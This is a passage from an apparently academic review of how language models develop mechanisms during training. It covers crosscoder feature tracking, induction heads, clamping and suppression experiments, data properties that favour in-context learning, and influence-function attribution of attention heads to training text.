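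Models seem to keep the pair rule even after their predictions move beyond it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that could reproduce pair predictions with nearly all the other weights set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough to do this well, whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, the predictions from a set of 0.17% of the weights (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back) had a correlation of 0.959 with the pair predictions.

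These sets matched pair frequencies best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did, and they still matched well at the end of training. Removing them severely damaged finished models, so later mechanisms seem to build on the pair predictions rather than replace them. The search also found such sets in untrained networks, though they matched less well, so the damage from removal is better evidence that trained models rely on these sets than their existence is.

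### Following features through a run

Frequency counts can't show how a model comes to represent something like a plural subject. Sparse autoencoders might, but if a researcher trains a separate one on each checkpoint, nothing links feature 12 in one to any feature in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. In the notation used earlier for autoencoders, it approximates the activation vector at checkpoint c as

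x(c) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ(c)

For each token, the crosscoder uses the activations from all the checkpoints to compute a single amount zⱼ for each feature, which every checkpoint shares. Each feature has a separate direction dⱼ(c) at each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty applies to the amount multiplied by the length of the direction, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. If the directions for a plural-noun feature had lengths of 0.02, 0.4 and 1.0 at three successive checkpoints, we would conclude that the feature formed between the first and the last.

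*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Some features already existed in the random starting network and gradually faded, which fits the earlier finding that autoencoders extract features from untrained models. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the loss had already fallen close to the lowest value possible using only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that models first learn coarse statistics and only then build most of their features.

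In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction needs information about preceding tokens. The dates are harder to reconcile with those of Olsson and colleagues, because step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens, well after their window. The two studies used different models, and the date given for induction also depends partly on how researchers look for it. Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that copy random tokens, while Ge and colleagues looked for features in a single middle layer that activate when a particular pattern repeats.

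Ge and colleagues also examined sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns formed before features that recognise the intervening phrase. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the choice of verb, and keeping only those features largely preserved it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied agreement in larger models. Pythia-1B's accuracy was about 50%, chance level, after 128 million tokens. It rose to over 90% by 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how far setting each feature to zero would push the model towards the wrong verb. They then divided each feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total across all three, ignoring the signs.

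| Feature in Pythia-1B | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments mattered most early in training, and features for grammatical categories mattered more later. The preposition feature had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint, long after accuracy had levelled off. Evidently, a model can keep changing how it does a task without getting noticeably better at it. OLMo-1B, another open model, was still developing more abstract features up to 3 trillion tokens.

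After 6 billion tokens of training, BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, had a feature that detected main verbs only in English. Another responded to words for a boss in several languages, including "chief" and the Spanish "jefe". By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important agreement features than before. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, possibly because their agreement rules are more complicated.

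The shares in the table are relative, so they don't show how large an effect was. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. They also couldn't detect a feature that mattered only between two of the checkpoints they chose.

### Sudden gains under a smooth curve

The bump that Olsson and colleagues found is unusual, since most of a loss curve is smooth. But a smooth curve can be the sum of many abrupt changes. If a model acquired a hundred skills, each suddenly and at a different moment, and each lowered the average loss by 0.01, the curve would look like a gentle slope.

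Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such events. Training moves the weights in many directions at once. For a direction b, the contribution to the change in one token's loss between two checkpoints is approximately

⟨b, ∇L⟩ × ⟨b, Δθ⟩

The first factor is how steeply the loss slopes in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, then sum these contributions over the run to get a separate loss curve for each token in each direction. They then group tokens whose curves change at similar times.

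They tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 385, the last digits add up to 12, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens column. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could separate the digit positions, but no group was more than 51% carries. When they split the loss by direction, one group was 97% carries. About 36% of the groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, they found groups whose tokens shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

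A breakthrough here is a sharp change in one part of a token's loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues showed that tokens requiring the same skill can improve together along one direction, which an average would conceal. They didn't show that the model suddenly became able to carry, since the total loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth. Both models are tiny, and the method needs very frequent checkpoints, one every 20 steps for the addition model. In larger models, Ge and colleagues found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

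### What stays the same across models

To learn about language models in general from one training run, researchers need to know which of its details would recur in another. Trott found that preceding-token heads formed in varying positions but at very regular times. Across nine random starts of each of the four Pythia sizes, they emerged around step 1,000. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the preceding token. In larger models, this attention appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so some of them may use that information differently.

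In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits, including one for subject–verb agreement, across training checkpoints in Pythia models of different sizes. Trott reports that the circuits developed on similar schedules across sizes. In Biderman and colleagues' summary of the result, the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but some details of the parts that carry them out were not.

Biderman and colleagues cite work in which models that differ only in their random seed fall into distinct groups, which generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. This happens near the model sizes at which a capability begins to appear, so a researcher who studies only one model of that size could easily mistake one of several outcomes for the only one.

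These results affect how researchers should describe a mechanism. Trott distinguishes several ways in which two models' circuits can correspond, including what the parts do, where they are, when they form and how they interact. A description of induction heads by layer and number probably fits only one model, but a description of how the two heads work together can fit transformers of many sizes. The order in which models learn single-word frequencies, pairs and longer sequences is more general still, and holds even for networks without attention heads.

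A more general description isn't always better. Someone who wants to remove the induction heads from a particular model still has to find out which heads they are. And when different seeds produce different mechanisms, an average over all the runs may not describe any of them. If half the runs learned one rule and half learned another, it would be more useful to report both rules and how often each occurred.

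### Changes that happen together

Timing might provide stronger evidence if one change regularly came before another. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for such an ordering in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They chose 12 properties of text, such as a word's part of speech. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a property from the language model's activations. A probe's weights identify the directions that carry the property. They then compared how strongly the loss depended on the activations along those directions and along the directions from a probe trained on random labels.

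This dependence reached its first clear peak before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. So the loss often seems to become sensitive to a property before the property becomes much easier to read. But the order depends on how one dates the events. When Wang and colleagues dated the dependence by when half of its total over the run had accumulated, it came first for only 4 properties in each model. They warn that their measure isn't evidence that the model uses a property.

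Even if one change reliably precedes another, a third could cause both, and many things change early in training. In Pythia, heads that attend to the preceding token emerge around step 1,000, when most features begin to form. In Pythia-410M, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rises fastest around step 1,400. Any two of these changes would look closely matched if plotted together.

Repeating the training run from different random initializations makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause, which would be present in every run. If models learn to pass information between layers at about 2.5 billion tokens, induction heads and other in-context mechanisms could appear together every time, even if neither depended on the other.

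## Experiments that alter the network while it trains

When two changes happen together, a researcher can interfere with one during training and see what happens to the other. If a model needs attention heads that attend to the preceding token before it can learn from its prompt, supplying those heads from the first step should make that ability appear earlier, and preventing them from forming should delay or stop it.

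Ablating part of a finished model can't show whether training required that part, because the model may rely on something it could have done without had it trained differently. The part may also be vestigial. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of object. These neurons seemed promising and interpretable until researchers found that they damaged performance. Later work tracked them through training and suggested that they were left over from an early stage.

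### Clamping the steps of an induction head

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues asked why induction heads form so abruptly. They trained a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no feed-forward layers. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

Each training sequence showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of the pictures. The model had to give the label for the repeated picture. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to look back at the earlier pictures and labels. With five possible labels, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2,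 or 0.69. It stayed there for a long time, then improved suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts: the first-layer head marks each label with the picture before it, the second-layer head searches for the label marked with the current picture, and the second-layer head copies that label to the output. To clamp a part, they overwrote its activations at every training step with the values that a perfect version would produce, while the gradient updated everything else as usual. For example, to clamp the search, they forced one second-layer head to put all its attention on the correct label, so the model only had to learn to turn that label into an answer.

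| Clamped throughout training | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the preceding token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer part | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer part and copying to the output | Nearly smooth decline |
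| The first-layer part and the search | Smooth decline |

The plateau therefore seems to come from the parts having to develop together. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that learns three vectors through their product. With single numbers in place of vectors, its loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

and the derivative with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this derivative is about −0.01, so a hardly moves, and the same goes for b and c. Once each has crept up to 0.5, the derivative is −0.22, about 22 times as steep, and learning takes off. If the experimenter clamps b and c at 1, the derivative with respect to a is −(1 − a), which is already −0.9 at the start. The loss then falls immediately and levels off without a plateau. In the transformer, likewise, copying the attended label is of little use while the head attends to the wrong one, and finding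 the right label gains little until the head can copy it.

Most earlier work focused on the search and assumed that copying was easy. Singh and colleagues found that either could cause a delay. Adding more kinds of picture slowed only the search, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. In the full model, both changes appeared simply as a later drop in loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason that extra labels did here.

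When the researchers took checkpoints from an ordinary run and corrected the attention in each, copying also appeared to develop abruptly. In that run, copying had developed alongside an unfinished search, so its curve had the same shape as the other curves. Only a run with a perfect search from the beginning showed that copying could develop smoothly.

They also trained the model with seven of the eight second-layer heads switched off. The model still learned the task whichever head they left on, but it learned it later. The extra heads evidently speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

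But clamps have side effects. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the preceding token, learning became much slower, possibly because some of those heads had been helping with copying. Their clamp on the first-layer part also separated two kinds of information that normally share the residual stream, which they acknowledge makes the task a bit easier. Fixing the weights instead would have caused a different problem, because networks with different starting weights store the same information in different directions. A second layer learned more slowly from a finished first layer if the two came from different seeds.

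### Discouraging copying in a larger model

Singh and colleagues explain how a small model learns to copy, but not whether a language model must learn to copy before it can learn other things from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues' observation of a joint change had also left this open. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested it in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using models of 1 billion weights and ordinary text. If a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the same context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. The models still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the total, but were not trained to predict them.

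After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the drop in copying. The altered model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

The altered model still learned other things from examples about as well as the normal one. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers need not appear in the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Under that condition, the two models acquired the ability at similar points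 in training.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the sudden arrival of copying has to precede few-shot learning in general. But the main comparison used one seed for each model, and some copying survived the treatment, so few-shot learning could still need at least a little copying. The result doesn't conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's ablations, since a model that has developed induction heads may come to depend on them for tasks that another model solves differently.

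### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had earlier used a penalty to keep a particular kind of attention from forming in BERT-Base. This 12-layer masked language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. Saphra, whose objections to ablation are discussed above, is a co-author.

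Some heads in such models attend from a word to other words that are grammatically related to it. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". This attention pattern appeared suddenly after about 20,000 training steps. Soon afterwards the model got much better at BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence such as "These patients do respect themselves" to an ungrammatical one ending in "himself".

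To see whether the attention caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting masked words. The sum runs over pairs of words that a parser identified as grammatically connected, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

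| Change to the loss | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | General language tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

The permanent penalty prevented the sudden gain in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. However, the model still scored 67%, where guessing would give 50%, so it learned a good deal of grammar without the attention. They acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what they need. Rewarding the attention didn't raise the grammar score, and it made the model worse at nearly everything else.

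Brief suppression lowered the loss by 0.02, which means that the model typically gave the hidden word about 2% more probability. This advantage was no longer significant after longer training. After the suppression, grammatical attention appeared earlier and more strongly than usual. Chen and colleagues think that the penalty gave the model time to learn a competing strategy, which probably relied more on distant words and less on sentence structure.

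The results depended heavily on when the penalty was lifted. At around 6,000 steps, the penalised models improved suddenly, which the researchers attribute to this other strategy. Lifting the penalty during that improvement produced the worst models. The longer the penalty stayed on, the weaker the later rise in grammatical attention became, until it no longer occurred.

Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. This seems to conflict with the intervention's result, but a model may need only a certain amount of this attention, and all 25 may have had enough. That would also explain why the reward didn't help. Without the intervention, someone looking at those 25 models might have dismissed the attention as a by-product.

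The penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically connected words are often close together. Penalising another model for attending to equally close but unconnected words would help separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues do have one good reply, which is that the gain in grammar still came after grammatical attention when they changed the time at which that attention appeared. Some closely related property might be the real cause, but its timing would have to change with that of the attention in every case.

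Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same penalty to two-layer models that predict the next token, and grammar scores also fell. A separate penalty on copying lowered their measure of in-context learning. They mainly studied how well a model's predictions match the time people spend reading each word. This match gets worse after specialized heads form, and penalizing grammatical attention tended to improve it by the end of training. They caution that other changes from the same period may have occurred despite both penalties.

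### Supplying attention for factual recall

Recalling a fact requires both stored information and a way to retrieve it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people to find out which of the two develops first. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers used many sentence templates for each attribute and tested a model on wordings it had never seen for that person, so memorising sentences wouldn't be enough. Their standard model was a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million weights, not counting token embeddings.

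The model first learned how common each value was overall. If 100 university subjects are equally likely, for example, knowing only these frequencies gives a loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, when predicting a person's subject. Performance then stayed at about this level for a long time. In the last phase, the model gradually learned which attributes belonged to which person.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to how errors travel back through the network. Earlier research on recall found that a model combines the tokens of a person's name at the name's last token, where feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the person. A later attention layer then carries the relevant fact to the position where the model predicts the answer. To store "Cairo" under the right name, the feed-forward layers at the name must receive the error made when predicting "Cairo". That error travels back through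 the same attention connections, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 earlier tokens, including the last token of the name. That token then gets 2% of the error signal that passes back through what the head copied. If the head later puts 80% of its attention on that token, the signal there is 40 times as strong. Learning is therefore possible before the attention forms, but very slow.

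To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved it at several stages. They then trained a new model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved reference model produced on the same text. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the reference model attended mostly to words that indicate the kind of attribute, such as "lives in", and less to the name.

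The researchers replaced the attention in every layer, so the experiment shows that attention was delaying learning, but not that the recall circuit they suspected was responsible. Their evidence for that circuit is only a correlation, in that attention from the attribute to the name increased during the plateau. The same three phases appeared in a recurrent network, so the problem of getting errors back to the right tokens may not be specific to attention.

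The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One possible explanation is that a model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes go with the name. This can't be the whole explanation, because supplying the attention removed the plateau without making anyone appear more often. But when each person appears less often, names could take longer to become useful, which would delay the attention itself.

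Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making some people appear more often than others in the training data. The i-th person appeared with a probability proportional to i^(−α), so α = 0 treats everyone equally, and at α = 0.7 the first person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateaus, whatever the number of people, while higher values probably led the model to overfit the most common ones. Uneven data also slows the last phase, because the model takes longer to learn rare people.

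The researchers got around this by training the model on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally. When the population was large, the model gained more knowledge this way than with any fixed distribution they tried. Apparently a model can learn how to retrieve facts by training on a few people, then use the same attention patterns for the rest. When they later trained a finished model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed, even though it quickly lost many of the old facts.

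Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar bottleneck in Pythia models trained on ordinary text. They took the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. They chose the heads that had the largest effect, and they didn't continue training from the altered checkpoint.

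Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, predicting 16 binary digits that each depended on three digits in the input. Normally its loss fell in jumps, as it learned which input positions mattered for one output after another. When they biased its attention towards the correct positions, a technique they took from Gopalani and Hu, it learned smoothly and almost at once. However, Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often develop a partial solution during the plateau before such a jump.

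### How far "this had to form first" holds

Supplying a part tests whether the model was held back by lacking it, while suppressing the part tests whether the model can learn another way. When Zucchet and colleagues supplied attention patterns, the plateau vanished, which showed that the model's attention had been holding it back. A model denied those patterns might still have learned the facts more slowly by another route. Both large suppression experiments found that models had other ways to learn. BERT learned part of its grammar without much grammatical attention, and the models of Şahin and colleagues learned from examples with much less copying.

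All of these experiments also create conditions that don't occur in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues combined a perfect first-layer part with a second layer of random weights. Normally the two develop together and may adapt to each other's faults. A clamped run shows what the remaining parts can learn under the altered conditions, and applying the result to a normal run requires assuming that they learn in much the same way there. Varying the time of the intervention, as Chen and colleagues did, makes this assumption easier to accept, because an artefact of one particular combination would be less likely to appear at every time tested.

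These experiments are also harder to do on large models, partly because retraining is expensive and partly because the experimenter must know what a perfect version of a part would do in order to clamp it. Singh and colleagues could write down the correct attention for a task with two pictures, and Chen and colleagues could get grammatical connections from a parser. But for most of what a large language model does, nobody can specify the right attention pattern in advance. Borrowing patterns from a finished model avoids this problem, but then the experimenter may not know which part of the borrowed attention made the difference.

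## Experiments that change the training data

Experimenters can change the training text without knowing in advance how a mechanism should work, which clamping requires. Developers already choose and filter this text. Some experimenters alter a statistical property of the entire training set, while others delete or duplicate particular pieces of text and retrain the model.

### Data properties that favour in-context learning

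When large language models first learned new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, it was unclear why they could, since nobody had trained them to do it. Earlier researchers had trained networks to learn from examples by reassigning the labels in every training sequence, which made memorising them useless. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether natural data has properties that also push models to learn from examples in context, though less strongly.

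Chan and colleagues tested this with pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight pictures with their labels, then a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. But in some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence. To find out which strategy a trained model used, they showed it two characters it had never seen and assigned their labels at random in each sequence.

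Models trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse on a test of memorised labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. So did giving a character several possible labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Language resembles this data in several ways. A rare surname may occur five times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and the meaning of a word like "bank" varies between texts but rarely within a single text.

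In the experiments described so far, no model could both memorise labels and learn new ones from the sequence. A model could do both when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues set the frequencies with the formula that Zucchet and colleagues later used for people, in which a higher α means a more uneven distribution. At α = 1, the model memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in many languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

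These models predicted labels for pictures, so the results only suggest an explanation for language models. The data also wasn't enough by itself, because recurrent networks trained on it never learned from context.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied how repetition in training text affects the emergence of induction heads. They measured repetition by its frequency, the proportion of tokens that are the second A in a sequence A B … A, and its reliability, how often B follows that second A. They used word-pair statistics from English web pages to generate artificial texts with different frequencies and reliabilities, then trained 60 small transformers on these texts.

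With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values reversed, they didn't, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. A likely reason is that in the second text, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. The boundary that Aoyama and colleagues fitted is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

B has to follow a second A about 37% of the time if second A's make up 10% of the tokens, and about 89% of the time if they make up 1%. The boundary is where the predicted head score reaches half its maximum, so weaker heads can form slightly below it.

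Repetition alone wasn't enough to produce the full attention pattern. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the repetitions the experimenters added, no head developed the pattern even with both numbers at 0.9, though other measures showed partial signs of copying. Skewed word frequencies, which had mattered so much in Chan and colleagues' experiments, made a difference only near the boundary.

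In ordinary English text, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had started to form, but had no significant effect on when they started. That depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence):

steps before the heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the heads form by about 23%, but the model reads about 55% more tokens in those steps. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 in models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The batch sizes that produced the earliest heads did not produce the lowest final loss. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a model whose heads form early ends up working differently.

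### Influence functions

To find out which documents in a real training set produced a mechanism, one could delete each document in turn and retrain, but that would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use this form:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, θ stands for the trained weights, and f is the quantity to explain, usually the loss on some test text. The formula estimates how fast f would change if z counted for slightly more in training. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves. In directions where it curves sharply,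 moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ shrinks the movement. Multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in f.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it lowers the loss on z at a rate of 0.4. Suppose also that the curvature is 2 and f rises by 3 for each unit of weight. The influence of z on f is then −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. With 1,000 training examples, deleting z lowers its share of the average by 1/1,000, so f should fall by about 0.0006.

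The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. A language model that is still forming its induction heads meets neither condition. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC.

Such estimates may be unreliable. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual and predicted changes in loss. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, EK-FAC and another popular method did no better than guessing. Their own method calculates influence exactly by working backwards through every training step, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the true losses. However, each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as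 the training run, and the predictions become less accurate with larger removals. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes approximations that need less computation. A high EK-FAC influence score is best treated as a reason to run a retraining experiment.

### Tracing an attention head to its training text

Chen and colleagues modified the standard method by replacing the test loss with a score for one attention head and calculating the gradients and curvature using only that head's weights. For an induction head, the score is how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. For a head that attends to the preceding token, the score is the amount of attention it gives that token.

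Using only one head's weights makes the calculation feasible but leaves out indirect effects. For example, a text might help an induction head by strengthening the earlier head whose output the induction head uses, and the text's score for the induction head wouldn't include that effect.

They trained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights and scored every training sample from the period in which the induction heads formed, roughly a million samples per model. In the 14-million model, the induction head formed between steps 1,200 and 2,000, whereas the period they studied in the 160-million model ended at step 800. Aoyama and colleagues found instead that size doesn't matter, but they tested no model as small as the 14-million one.

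Chen and colleagues then trained the models again. In some runs, they prevented the highest-scoring samples from changing the weights, which amounts to deleting them. In others, they inserted extra copies. They altered about 10% of the samples in the period, which is less than 0.1% of the samples a full Pythia run would use. Deleting the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect, and duplicating random samples had much less effect than duplicating the selected ones.

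Many of the selected samples were extremely repetitive. The main sources were LaTeX (a typesetting language) and XML (a format that labels data with tags), along with program code, database rows and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". One sample was a colour-settings file in which every entry used the same tags around a nearly identical block of characters. Aoyama and colleagues' results suggest that such text should help because an opening tag is a very reliable guide to what comes next.

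A simple count of repeated phrases doesn't seem to fully explain which samples were selected. As a further control, Chen and colleagues duplicated other samples that matched the selected ones in source, predictability, and repeated two- and three-token sequences. The samples chosen by influence still had a stronger effect.

Influence was very uneven across samples. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive score. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the model's other induction heads, so the method seems to find text that favours copying in general.

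Chen and colleagues next tried to generate such text. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the 14-million model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to produce new text from them. The researchers added this text to the training data around the time the heads formed. The scores below measure the head's attention to the correct token, from 0 to 1.

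| Pythia model | Score without synthetic text | Score with synthetic text | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

These gains of about 0.05 are modest, but patterns from the smallest model helped all four models. They helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns, which raised its score by only 2.6%. In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than real text when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 samples, but real text worked better at 100,000, probably because the patterns had become too repetitive.

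They also scored training samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and again found repetition, often in looser forms such as lists of months with figures. They didn't retrain those models, so the causal role of this text in them is untested. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to refusals, tracing them to fine-tuning examples through sparse autoencoder features.

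### Faster formation or different heads

The runs with deleted text and the runs with duplicated text eventually reached similar head scores, so the selected samples mainly changed how quickly the heads formed. Chen and colleagues accept this and attribute the heads to the training data as a whole, but they also call the samples necessary. It would be more accurate to say that the samples are necessary for the heads to form at the usual point in training.

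In another run, they masked a random 95% of the samples in the period, and the induction score still rose, so the heads don't depend on a few irreplaceable documents. Repetitive text may still matter, because a random 5% of the data contains about the same proportion of LaTeX and XML as the whole. The gradient from that 5% is noisier, but on average it should point in much the same direction.

The influential samples were also spread evenly through the period, so a sudden supply of repetitive text can't explain why the heads formed suddenly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later, the replacements worked too. The researchers suggest that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and that repetitive text speeds this up. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, where a steady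 supply of data produced a sudden change because the parts of the mechanism had to develop together.

More drastic changes to the data can stop induction heads from forming. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the heads never appeared when repetition was too rare or unreliable. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent the copying mechanism in a model of 3 million weights by changing how much particular tokens counted in training. Deleting a tenth of the samples for part of a run probably leaves ordinary text with much more reliable repetition than the heads need to form. If so, the amount of reliable repetition determines whether the heads form, and the particular documents that supply it mostly affect how quickly they do.

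Tracking a single head can also exaggerate an intervention's effect on the model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 under an intervention, while other heads became stronger and apparently compensated. The smallest model showed much less compensation.

### Did the heads improve in-context learning?

Deleting the influential text also worsened in-context learning, and duplicating the text improved it. Chen and colleagues measured this with a score much like that of Olsson and colleagues, except that it compared the 500th token with the average of the first 50. They call the result "direct causal evidence" that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but say that "latent confounders remain a possibility".

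That caveat is serious because the experiment changed the training text, not the induction heads. Training on XML files encourages a model to copy, but also to learn the file format and track which tags are still open. As in the placebo problem, learning these things could lower the loss late in a document even if the induction heads contributed nothing.

One way to test this would be to duplicate the same text while holding the induction heads at their usual strength. If in-context learning still improved, the text must also have helped in some other way. Crosbie and Shutova intervened on the heads, but only in models that had already been trained.

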